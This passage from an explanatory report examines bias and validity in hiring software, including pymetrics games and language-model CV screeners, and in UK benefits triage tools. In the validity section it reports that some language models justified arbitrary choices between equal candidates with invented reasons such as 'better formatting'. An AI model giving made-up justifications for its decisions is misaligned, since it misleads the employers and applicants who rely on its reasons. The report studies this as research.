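| Both jobs together | 1,160 of 2,000 (58%) | 528 of 1,000 (52.8%) | 0.91 |

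Most of the Black applicants in this example applied for the warehouse job, where the software treated both groups alike, and their results dilute the gap in the finance job. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for general readers, gives a different explanation, in which a model favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and the two biases cancel out. That can happen too, but only 4 of the 877 positions with enough data showed adverse impact on white applicants, so dilution probably explains more of the difference.

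After the correction, about 17% of computing and mathematical positions and 14% of business and finance positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants, compared with 3% of sales positions.

The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, 25.9% of all applications from this group. The share is large partly because a gap reaches statistical significance more easily when many people apply. Of all Black applicants, 30.7% applied to such positions. Stanford HAI gives this figure as 26%, which is the share of applications, not applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, and these received 14.7% of their applications. If Black and Asian applicants to all these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

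It is unclear why the gaps arise when applicants' race is not an input to the models. In Smith's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the researchers, Sarah Bana guessed that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. Taking risks, for example, may feel different to someone at the poverty line than to someone who has never missed a meal. She added that the employees used to train the models may not be diverse. The study has no causal evidence for either explanation.

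Pymetrics tries to remove such gaps when it builds a model, and outside researchers whose work it funded confirmed this for seven models. A model can pass a fairness test during development and still fail later if the applicants differ from the people in the test. Bommasani and colleagues did not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they could not check whether this had happened.

They also had no record of how recruiters would have judged the same applicants, so Stanford HAI's statement that the tools "increase racial bias" goes further than the evidence. Discrimination also occurs in hiring by other means. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names at 7% of positions. They measured discrimination differently, so comparing their 7% with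 the 10.6% does not show which method is fairer.

Missing data makes the 10.6% uncertain as well. About 62% of applicants did not identify themselves as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white, and some employers did not let pymetrics ask about race. The researchers expect they undercounted the people and positions affected. That seems right for the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who stated their race differ from those who didn't. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, and more than half gave none, so some of the 82 positions may fall outside US law.

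The data are also old. Harver bought pymetrics in 2022 and still sells the tests. According to pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, an audit of 2024 results found that Black applicants had the highest selection rate of the main racial groups, at 59.0%, compared with 57.1% for white and 53.9% for Asian applicants. The models may have improved, or the mix of jobs and applicants may have changed. The audit's figures are again pooled, so they do not show whether particular positions still have adverse impact. Harver did not respond to a request for comment on the study, according to Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026).

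### Rejection from every position

Critics of shared hiring software worry that an applicant rejected by one employer loses the chance of being accepted by another if both use the same vendor. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes the case of Kyle Behm, who was rejected by one employer after another. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seems to have marked him down because of a mental health condition.

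In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring the problem by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects by the share expected if the decisions were unrelated. A result above 1 means that rejections are concentrated on the same people. They note that this can also happen without software, because employers often want similar things and recruiters share some prejudices.

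In the pymetrics data, systemic rejection means that the software recommended an applicant for none of the pymetrics-screened positions she applied for. This happened to 4% of the 522 people who applied for exactly ten positions, or about 20 people. The evidence is much stronger for people who applied for four positions, because there were 35,712 of them. The software rejected 10% of that group, about 3,600 people, every time. Most applicants (84%) applied for only one pymetrics-screened position, and the data do not show how anyone fared in applications that pymetrics did not screen.

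Some people will fail every time through bad luck. If each position rejected half of its applicants at random, about 6% of people who applied for four would fail all four, and about 0.1% of those who applied for ten would fail all ten. To estimate the rate expected by chance, the researchers multiplied the actual rejection rates of the positions each person had applied for, then averaged the results. Systemic rejection was more common than this estimate, however many positions people applied for.

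Shared models explain a small part of the excess. Pymetrics used 42 of its models for positions at more than one company, so someone who applied to two companies with the same model received the same score twice. The researchers found very few such applicants, although Lichtenberg writes as if this happens whenever two companies use pymetrics. Usually a different model scored the same stored results. Models that give similar weight to the same features will often score an applicant similarly, even if pymetrics trained them for different employers.

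The excess could also have causes other than a shared vendor. Someone poorly suited to all ten jobs would probably do badly with ten separate recruiters too. People who fail also have more reason to keep applying than people who find work, so low scorers may be overrepresented among those with many applications.

To see whether such clustering is normal, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, treating fictitious résumés that shared a name and other key characteristics as one applicant. Of the applicants whose résumés went to two jobs, 58.2% received no response from either employer, close to the 57.7% expected by chance. Results for applicants with more applications were also close to chance. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the excess may be a distinctive feature of screening by a single supplier.

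This comparison has a serious weakness. The experimenters designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, apart from the characteristics they were testing, so employers had few weak applicants they could agree to reject. Real applicants differ much more, and independent recruiters might well reject many of the same people. A better comparison would track real applicants across employers that use different suppliers.

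### Twenty-five applications instead of ten

The researchers also asked whether people could have escaped systemic rejection by applying more widely. A model always gives the same answer to the same input, so pymetrics could score people for jobs they had never applied for. It ran a random sample of people through its models and obtained usable results for 939 people and 495 models. Because the sample was random, the results don't depend on who decides to keep applying.

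None of the 939 people failed every model, and the person with the fewest recommendations received 52, from about 11% of the models. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers then limited each person to a more realistic set: the models that had actually scored her and any others that shared at least one applicant with them. This gave the average person 145 models instead of 1.23.

The researchers drew models at random from each person's set and measured the share of people rejected by every model drawn. That share fell below 0.1% only when they drew 25 models. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough. This is good evidence that the models tend to reject the same people, though it does not show whether those rejections are correct.

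The figure of 25 applies to the sample as a whole and does not guarantee success for any one applicant. If the person with only 52 recommendations had picked 25 of the 495 models at random, she would have had about a 6% chance of failing them all. A recommendation only puts an application in front of a recruiter, so getting an interview would usually take more attempts. In her interview with Smith, Bana advises job seekers to apply across different roles, industries and places, because further applications through the same supplier may not lead to a new evaluation.

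### Does a shared algorithm leave more people without work?

Hedden and Raghavan argue that shared algorithms need not leave more people without work. An employer that passes over one applicant hires another, so the number of people without work stays the same as long as the number of jobs does.

In the paper's example, two firms each hire one person from three candidates, A, B and C. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible orders, and C gets no job in the two that put her last. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 combinations, and C gets no job in 12 of them. Her risk is one in three either way, provided that all rankings are equally likely. With separate rankings, she could come second on both lists and still get no job.

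Hedden and Raghavan accept that the result would be different if every firm hired everyone above a fixed score. Separate algorithms would then get more people into work, but only because there would be more jobs. Pymetrics uses a fixed score, but to recommend people rather than hire them. Suppose 100 people apply to two employers with five jobs each, so ten people get jobs whichever software the employers use. Each employer's software rejects half of the applicants. If the employers share a model, it rejects the same 50 people twice, and recruiters consider the other 50. If they use two unrelated models, only about 25 people fail both, and about 75 reach at least one recruiter.

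The argument therefore holds for the number of people out of work. The pymetrics study doesn't contradict it, because the researchers had no data on who found a job. Sharing a model does change how many applicants ever reach a recruiter, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this matters much, since reaching a recruiter is often worth little if it doesn't lead to a job. They compare rejected applicants to a sports team that misses the playoffs but had a chance when the season began. Teams reach the playoffs by winning matches, so the comparison works well if the test measures what the job requires. A pymetrics applicant, however, may fail because she plays a game differently from 50 current employees.

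It also matters whether the same people miss out year after year. Long unemployment harms people's health and finances and makes later interviews less likely, so one person out of work for ten months may suffer more than ten people out of work for one month each. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm would account for new qualifications and recent job performance, so its rankings would change over time. But Pymetrics' models use only game results, and an applicant may have to wait up to 330 days to play again. Until then, no course or new job can improve her score. Even when she replays, she can do little to improve it if the games measure stable traits.

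They acknowledge that their model leaves out other features of real hiring. Employers don't all recruit at the same time, and candidates don't apply everywhere. An applicant who can consider only a few local employers will find it harder to avoid a hiring model that employers share than one who can move across the country.

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that sharing an algorithm wastes information, since employers that judge candidates independently may notice people whom others have missed. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with separate estimates of each candidate's ability hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate. Combining all the separate estimates into one shared score worked best, though this may be too expensive in practice. Pymetrics's models mostly use the same 12 games rather than combining independent estimates,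 so a candidate's unrepresentative result can affect all of them.

A shared system makes some problems easier to find. Bommasani and colleagues could examine 1,746 positions because one company held all the records, and collecting the same data from 156 employers would have been far harder. But the supplier must be willing to share its data, and the researchers worry that their findings will discourage other suppliers from doing so.

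Employers can also check the software themselves by letting a random sample of applicants past it and seeing how they do, as Bana suggests. An average position has about 1,000 applications marked "do not recommend". Recruiters could read 20 of them in about an hour, at three minutes each, and interview any applicants who looked suitable. If the employer did this for many positions and hired some of them, it would begin to learn whether the games predict how well people do the job.

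## Language models as CV screeners, and the people who check them

Pymetrics has to train a separate model for each client, but a general language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can screen applicants without client-specific training. Developers train it on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. An employer can give it a job posting and a CV and ask whether the applicant deserves an interview.

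Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many government agencies and smaller companies use language models without modification to screen CVs, and that some recruiters do so without their employer's approval. Reliable figures are scarce because companies don't disclose these arrangements.

### From a prompt to a rejection

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used a short prompt, the text a user gives the model. They instructed the model to act as a hiring manager and reply with one word, "yes" for a phone screen or "no" for none. The prompt then listed the firm's name, job title, location and posting date, followed by the candidate's name, education and work history. A program searched the reply for the first "yes" or "no".

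Here the model makes the selection that a recruiter used to make on a first reading. The employer has no score to inspect and no threshold to adjust, and can only reword the prompt and see whether the answers change. If the employer's software turns every "no" into a rejection email, the rejection is an automated decision, and the one-word answer contains no reasons to pass on to the applicant.

The same model can also give a score out of 100, compare two candidates, rank a list or write a summary for a recruiter. Its biases and accuracy depend on which of these the employer asks for.

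### Audits that change only the name

To test whether a name affects a model's answer, researchers give the model two profiles that differ only in the name. Economists developed this method by sending fictitious applications to employers. In an experiment in Boston and Chicago, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that applications with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. The method isolates the effect of the name, but a name can suggest education, income or citizenship as well as race.

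Gao and colleagues created four pairs of profiles for each of 6,006 entry-level US job postings, or 24,024 pairs in total. They gave every pair to 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, and set each model to choose its most probable word so that chance would have little effect.

Only the pairs with two different answers provide evidence of bias. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. It accepted only the white-coded name in 953 of them and only the Black-coded name in 443:

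gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

The researchers used McNemar's test to check whether such a split could be due to chance:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b and c are the two counts. The result for GPT-3.5-turbo is about 186. If names made no difference, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-coded names. Seven clearly favoured Black-coded names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points. Two more also favoured Black-coded names, but their gaps were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested, and four showed no significant gap. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the 12 later models with complete results, ten favoured women, by up to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap.

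Gao and colleagues suggest that developers caused the reversal by training newer models to behave acceptably. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Their panel includes only one model from 2023, so the study is weak evidence about how models in general behaved three years earlier, though it is good evidence about recent models.

A small average gap can also hide many changed answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the largest racial gap, at 3.01 points, but it gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. That works out at about 2,180 pairs in which it accepted only the Black-coded name and 1,460 in which it accepted only the white-coded one. Most of these differences cancel out in the average, but each would have left an applicant without a phone call for a reason unrelated to the job.

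### How human recruiters compare

The usual human baseline is the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters at large US companies. Gao and colleagues put the experiment's gap in favour of white names at 1.6 points, after adjusting for employer and occupation. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) gives 2.1 points for the same experiment and mentions no adjustment. On either figure, the 2023 model was about as biased as the employers, or more so. All but one of the later models had a gap no larger than the employers' gap, usually in the opposite direction.

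The comparison is rough because how much a percentage-point gap matters depends on the overall callback rate. Bertrand and Mullainathan found a 50% difference, but it amounted to only about 3.2 percentage points because employers responded to so few applications. The economists also recorded whether a company responded, but not whether a person or software had read the application, so software may have contributed to the "human" figure.

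Still, the case for automation depends partly on how biased human recruiters are. Keita and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 field experiments in 30 countries, which found that racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring was widespread and had changed little over time. Replacing a language model with recruiters therefore does not rid an employer's hiring of bias.

### Why other audits give different answers

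The job postings in Gao and colleagues' study did not describe duties or requirements, so the models had little basis for judging whether a candidate suited the job. The candidates were invented, and each model considered them one at a time. The researchers also switched off the intermediate reasoning that some models write before they answer. An employer's product may differ on all these points.

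Many commercial tools rank applicants instead of giving a yes or no for each. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, point out in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that matching systems return an ordered shortlist. Like Eightfold's software, these systems compare embeddings of the CV and the job description and rank applicants by similarity. A slight change in similarity could push an applicant off the shortlist even if a yes/no answer would have stayed the same.

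Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested this kind of ranking in 2024 and found the opposite of Gao and colleagues' result. The three models they used favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time, according to the University of Washington, where both work. The models never ranked Black men's names above white men's.

When leading models scored about 361,000 fictitious CVs in an experiment, they showed yet another pattern, favouring women but putting Black men at a disadvantage. The researchers summarise the experiment in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*. Keita and colleagues also cite work by Karvonen and Marks, who added realistic context to the prompt and found gaps in interview rates of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates, four times the largest racial gap in Gao and colleagues' study.

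Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries. They took 2,484 anonymous CVs and added male or female names, titles, pronouns and descriptions, leaving the work history, education and skills unchanged. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by between 1.0% and 2.8%. Part of the gap came from the added descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. With identical descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

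An employer could therefore find that its screening prompt slightly favours women while its salary prompt favours men. An audit that finds no bias in a model is weak evidence about a product that uses the same model with a different prompt, so the employer has to test the complete system, including its prompts, on its own jobs.

### Whether the model picks the better candidate

A screening model is valid if it responds to qualifications that matter for the job and ignores everything else. This is separate from treating groups equally, since a model that chose applicants by lottery would treat every group alike but be useless. Validity is hard to measure with real applicants because nobody knows for certain which of them is best.

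Castleman and colleagues avoided this problem by constructing pairs with a known answer. They collected 186 job descriptions and had language models write a CV that met all the requirements of each job. They then removed one, two or three required qualifications to make a weaker version, or added as many preferred qualifications to make a stronger one. Nine models had to choose the better candidate or abstain. The table gives the share of pairs in which each of four models chose correctly. Each range covers the results for CVs written by two different models.

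| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

The best models were very good at spotting large differences and less reliable with small ones, which are probably common among applicants for competitive jobs. Newer and larger models generally did better, so those released since the study may well beat these figures. But an employer that picks an older or smaller model to save money could get results near the bottom of the table.

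The typical model abstained in 93% of its errors and chose the weaker candidate in the other 7%. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, choosing the weaker candidate in 65% of its errors. An abstention does little harm if the case then goes to a recruiter. But if the software treats it as a "no", or the employer doesn't allow abstentions, a qualified applicant can lose out.

When two candidates were equally qualified, the right response was to abstain. In tests on software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained in 99% of pairs and GPT-5 in 98%, but Gemma 3 12B abstained in 37% and Llama 3.1 8B in only 18%. Some models justified an arbitrary choice with an invented reason, such as "better formatting" when the two CVs had much the same format. When the researchers forced a choice between equally qualified candidates, the models tended to select white men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost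 no difference between groups.

Real CVs are messier, and accuracy fell by an average of nine points across models on anonymised ones from an internet forum. GPT-5 dropped from 94% to 87%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 72% to 43%. The tests are also easier than most hiring decisions, because the "better" candidate has everything the other has and something more, while real applicants usually have different strengths. The study does not measure how well anyone would do the job.

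### The form of the question and the order of the CVs

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) compared six ways of asking language models to assess similar CVs. They wrote 210 versions of CVs for 14 jobs in India and ran four models 20 times on each. Yes/no answers changed least when qualifications changed, and scores from 0 to 100 changed most.

Yes/no shortlisting decisions can hide differences in how a model scores candidates. For a software engineering job, the model MiniMax-M3 gave the standard CV an average score of 72.0. The score fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones. But when they asked only whether to shortlist the candidate, the model answered yes for all three versions every time. This suggests that a yes/no audit like Gao and colleagues' could miss biases that would show up in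 scores.

Different models use the scoring scale differently. For each model, Roy and colleagues identified the threshold that best matched its own yes/no answers. These thresholds ranged from 53 to 73. An employer that changed models but kept its threshold at 60 could unintentionally make its screening much stricter or looser.

Comparing candidates directly introduces another error. All four models chose the stronger candidate more often when her CV came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose her less than half the time when her CV came first. An employer can detect this by running each comparison in both orders, and can then give a recruiter the pairs where the answers conflict.

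Roy and colleagues found that surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes had no overall effect on scores, but individual scores could still differ sharply. GPT-OSS-120B gave the original version of one CV 85 under both the names Pooja Nadar and Pooja Duraisamy, but it gave a weakened version 55 under Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. In other cases the protected group's surname got the higher score, so the differences balanced out across the whole test.

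### When the model only writes a summary

Some employers use a model only to summarise each CV and leave the choice to recruiters. Kula's software, for example, lists each applicant's strengths and gaps. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) used nearly a million generated summaries to test whether this approach removes the influence of the applicant's name. The researchers gave each CV eight names in turn, suggesting men and women from four racial groups, and asked four models to write three sentences of facts and one on how well the applicant suited the job.

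The facts stayed largely the same whatever the name. The evaluative sentence usually did too, but it changed noticeably in a minority of cases. For one chief executive job, Llama wrote that an applicant with an Asian woman's name had "the ability to direct staff". When the same CV had a Black man's name, it wrote of "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability", which sounds more like a description of work already done.

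To see whether such differences matter, the researchers had two models rate each applicant's fit from 1 to 10. They set a pass mark of 6 and counted how often one name passed and another failed on the same CV.

| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The CV itself | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the evaluative sentence | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

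The evaluative sentence alone made decisions less stable, while the full summary did about as well as the CV. Judges who read the CV scored some racial groups consistently higher than others. With only the evaluative sentence, those group differences became negligible, but individual results varied more. An audit that compares selection rates between groups would miss this added variation.

Much of the variation had little to do with names. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a new name changed the evaluative sentence sharply, running the model again with the same name also changed it sharply. Employers can check for this at little cost by generating each summary twice and having a recruiter read the full CV whenever the two versions differ a lot. Nghiem and colleagues estimate that this would catch about three quarters of the risky cases.

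This study used models as judges, so it does not show how recruiters would react. But a recruiter who reads only the summary can't notice what the model left out. She has the authority to change the outcome but lacks the information that human review requires.

### Do people correct a biased recommendation?

Employers often respond to concerns about bias by having a person make the final choice. In 2025, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this safeguard in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 US participants recruited online, most of whom were not hiring professionals.

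Each participant completed four rounds. In every round they read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good qualifications. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, which let the researchers discard rounds where the participant hadn't paid attention. After they removed those rounds and others affected by an error in the recommendations, 1,526 remained.

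The first round had no recommendations. The other three came with what participants believed was advice from an AI system, though the researchers had set it themselves. One set of recommendations was balanced, one was moderately biased and one was severely biased. The moderate bias copied the rates at which three real models had favoured white candidates, or reversed them. These are the results for well-paid jobs:

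| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Chance that a participant chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants reproduced them almost exactly. When the bias was severe, participants resisted a little, but for low-paid jobs they still sided with the favoured group about 85% of the time. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), this suggests that any awareness of the bias was too weak to cancel it out.

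The 90% figure is the share of selections that were mostly white, not the share of chosen candidates who were white. Participants had to pick three people from two white and two other qualified candidates, so "mostly white" always meant two white candidates and one other. At that rate, each white candidate had about a 95% chance of selection and each of the others about 55%. The impact ratio is 0.58, far below the four-fifths mark. Without recommendations, all four had about a 75% chance.

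The design made the advice easy to follow, because the four main candidates were equally good and accepting the recommendations saved effort without lowering quality. The experiment shows that a reviewer may add no protection when candidates are similarly qualified, and large applicant pools contain many such candidates. The software never recommended the unsuitable candidate, so the experiment didn't test whether people would accept an obviously worse applicant on its recommendation. A recruiter who sees hundreds of recommendations might be more likely to notice a pattern than someone who sees three sets.

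Wilson and colleagues found only weak evidence that taking an implicit association test before choosing candidates reduces stereotyping. The test is a timed sorting task that measures how readily people link racial groups with high or low status. Participants who took it first were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

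Scepticism about the recommendations helped only in some cases. Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them shifted their choices by 4% on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49% when the bias went against those stereotypes. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 260 people, in which participants relied less on the recommendations if they noticed the bias.

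Professionals can also become less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones with a better system. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel". The result suggests that review could weaken as the software improves and errors become rarer.

### Recruiters who could search for themselves

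*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* analyses records from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where human involvement had a better result. Recruiters there search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first recommended 100 candidates, whom recruiters can examine or skip before searching for themselves. The software is a specialised matching model rather than a general language model. The search results hide names, photos and gender.

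The study covers 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. For each method, it divides the selection rate for women by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. The ratio was 0.70 for the software's top recommendations alone, 0.81 for recruiters who skipped its list, and 0.85 for those who examined the list and then searched.

The recruiters decided when to use the list, often based on the industry or how hard the job seemed to fill. The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may therefore reflect the kind of vacancy. A comparison within the 37,070 vacancies where they examined the list avoids this problem. The software's top recommendations for those jobs had a ratio of 0.71. The ratio was 0.79 among the recommended candidates whom recruiters contacted, and 0.88 among the candidates they found afterwards through their own searches.

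The ratios compare all women and men in the database, whether or not they were qualified for the job, so they cannot show how much of the remaining gap was discrimination. Jobindex also does not know who was eventually hired. But candidates responded positively about as often when the selection was more balanced, which is some evidence that recruiters did not balance it by contacting unsuitable people.

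Unlike the participants in the American experiment, these recruiters did this work for a living, could not see names, and used software whose bias was moderate. They could also go beyond the recommendations, while Wilson and colleagues' participants had to choose from the five people the software had assessed. An employer that gives its recruiters a ranked list and no time to look past it would lose the stage at which Jobindex's recruiters made their most balanced choices.

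## The UK benefits department: software that sorts letters and messages

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs most of the UK's benefits system and uses software to pick out the messages and letters that staff should deal with first. Like the ranking tools that some recruiters use, this software sets an order and leaves the decisions to people. Recruiters may never open the lowest-ranked applications, but DWP promises to read everything it receives, so a claimant whose message the software misses should only have to wait longer.

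A question about a payment date can usually wait a few days, but someone who is thinking of suicide or has nowhere to sleep may need help the same day.

### From search terms to a red flag

Universal Credit is a benefit for people who have a low income, are out of work or cannot work. More than 6 million people were claiming it in October 2023. Claimants can write to DWP at any hour through an online journal. According to DWP's staff guidance, *Journal messaging*, the journal is the main way of staying in contact with claimants, and one of its purposes is to prevent phone calls. Claimants pick a category for each message, such as payments or appointments, and the category determines who receives it.

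Specialist staff used to flag urgent messages by hand, which took more than 24 hours. Software now does this for about 2 million messages a month, according to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* (October 2025). It searches each message for a list of words and phrases, each with a weight. A logistic regression model, the same type as the spam filter described earlier, combines the weights of the terms found into a probability that the message is urgent. If the probability is above a threshold, the message appears in red on the case manager's dashboard. DWP's description does not include the terms, weights or threshold.

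In an invented example, the model starts from a total of −5, because most messages are not urgent, and adds 2.5 for "evicted" and 3 for "cannot cope". A message with both phrases totals 0.5, which the formula converts to a probability of 62%. With a threshold of 50%, the software flags it. If the claimant misspells "cope", the search may not find the second phrase. In that case, the total is −2.5 and the probability is 8%, so the software does not flag the message.

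DWP acknowledges that unusual spelling can lead to wrong predictions. People writing in a second language or in great distress are probably more likely to misspell words. The software also processes each message without any context, to limit the sensitive information it handles. "Please ring me about what I wrote yesterday" would therefore look routine, even if yesterday's message was alarming.

The case manager reads the flagged message, decides what to do and can remove the flag. Case managers can also flag messages that the software missed, and DWP can use their flags to retrain the model.

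### What happens to 2 million messages

In 2024, the software had a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7%. Turning these percentages into numbers of messages requires a base rate, which DWP does not give. The data it used to develop the model contained 53,635 urgent messages and 5,354,268 non-urgent ones, so 0.99% were urgent. If the same share applies to all 2 million messages, the monthly figures are roughly:

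urgent messages = 2,000,000 × 0.0099 ≈ 19,800

urgent messages flagged = 19,800 × 0.797 ≈ 15,800

all flagged messages = 15,800 ÷ 0.153 ≈ 103,300

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15,800 | 87,500 | 103,300 |
| Not flagged | 4,000 | 1,892,700 | 1,896,700 |
| Total | 19,800 | 1,980,200 | 2,000,000 |

The 1% figure is an assumption and could be well off. The non-urgent messages were only a random sample, with almost exactly 100 for every urgent one, so the developers may have chosen the ratio for convenience. If only 0.5% of messages are urgent, software with the same precision and recall would flag about 52,000 messages a month and miss about 2,000 urgent ones.

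A precision of 15.3% means more than five false flags for every correct one. DWP says low precision is to be expected when looking for something rare, which is fair. Assuming 1% of messages are urgent, a case manager who opened messages at random would have to read about 100 to find an urgent one, compared with six or seven flagged messages. A false flag also does little harm, since the claimant just gets a quicker reply.

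Because missing a message can do serious harm, there is a good case for keeping the threshold low despite the extra false flags, as long as staff keep taking the flags seriously. If most red messages are routine, some case managers may stop hurrying to open them.

By contrast, only about one in 470 of the unflagged messages would be urgent, so a case manager working through them has little reason to expect an emergency.

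### Misses that the training data hide

The true number of misses may be higher than 4,000. The model learned from flags that specialist staff had added under the old system, but those staff flagged only messages that contained particular key words. DWP acknowledges that the data may therefore label some urgent messages as non-urgent.

Suppose a claimant wrote, "My husband has taken my keys and my phone, so please don't ring." This could be an urgent sign of domestic abuse, but it might contain none of the key words. It would then appear in the training data as a message that needs no flag, and the model would learn not to flag similar messages.

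The same mistake can affect the test results. DWP set aside 20% of the data for testing, including about 10,700 messages labelled urgent. If the message about the keys were in the test set and the software did not flag it, the test would count that as a correct result. Recall calculated from these labels measures how well the software finds the types of message that staff used to flag, which may not include every type that needs a fast reply.

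For example, if there were another 5,000 urgent messages a month without key words and the software found none of them, it would be flagging 15,800 out of 24,800, and its real recall would be about 64%. The 2024 figure may also draw on flags that case managers added later, which would reveal some of these misses. But DWP does not explain how it calculated the figure, and this check would depend on busy staff flagging messages they had already opened.

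DWP could find out by having trained staff read a random sample of unflagged messages, whatever words they contained. If one in 470 were urgent, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 21 urgent messages. At a minute per message, reading the whole sample would take about 167 hours, which is little time for a system that handles 24 million messages a year. Finding many more than 21 would show that the labels had hidden a serious problem.

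### Letters tested against a list of labels

DWP also receives about 25,000 documents a day that are not its own forms. Most are letters, and DWP calls them all "whitemail". DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, published in November 2025, describes two tools that DWP built with the consulting firm Accenture to sort whitemail. One looks for people who may need urgent help, and the other identifies what a letter is about.

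The system converts each scanned letter to text, including any handwriting, and removes personal data. It then uses BART, a language model that Facebook released in 2019. The version DWP chose learned from pairs of sentences to judge whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To sort letters, the software turns each label into a statement, such as "This letter is about financial hardship", and the model estimates how likely the letter is to imply that statement.

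This method, called zero-shot classification, does not need thousands of letters that people have already labelled. It can also recognise a problem that the writer does not name. For example, a good model should connect "They have cut off the gas and I owe my neighbours for food" with the label "financial hardship", even though the sentence contains neither word.

The scanner has labels for eight vulnerabilities, including suicide and self-harm, domestic abuse, and drug and alcohol misuse. Letters that match one go on a daily list, which gives a document number and the type of vulnerability but no name. An analytics team checks the list and passes cases to the staff who handle the benefit or to specialist teams, who can open the original letter and decide whether to step in. Letters that match none go to the second tool, which gives them one of nine topic labels, such as "change of address",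 to help staff send them to the right office.

If the scanner misses a vulnerability, the topic label could make the letter look more routine than it is. A woman who has fled a violent partner might write mainly to give a new address. Labelled "change of address", her letter could go to staff who update the address without checking for anything else.

Vulnerability, which the scanner is meant to find, is also hard to define. Stephen Timms, the minister for social security, told the Work and Pensions Committee's *Safeguarding and culture at DWP* (2026) hearing that DWP was cautious about fixing a definition because vulnerability is "quite a fluid concept". People can be fine one week and vulnerable a few weeks later. Staff who know a claimant may notice such a change, but the scanner has only the letter and its eight labels.

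### Fifteen invented letters per theme

DWP tested the letter scanner far less thoroughly than the journal software, judging by its own account. During development it used at least 15 synthetic documents for each theme, some publicly available examples and two real letters with personal details removed. It reports that the model handled the test data "without failure".

A perfect score on 15 documents is weak evidence. A scanner that missed one letter in ten on a particular theme would still have a 21% chance of getting all 15 right. The developers also used these documents to adjust the labels and thresholds, so they were partly testing the model on material they had fitted it to. Two real letters cannot represent the 25,000 that arrive each day, because letters can be long and hard to read, or mention a crisis in passing on the second page.

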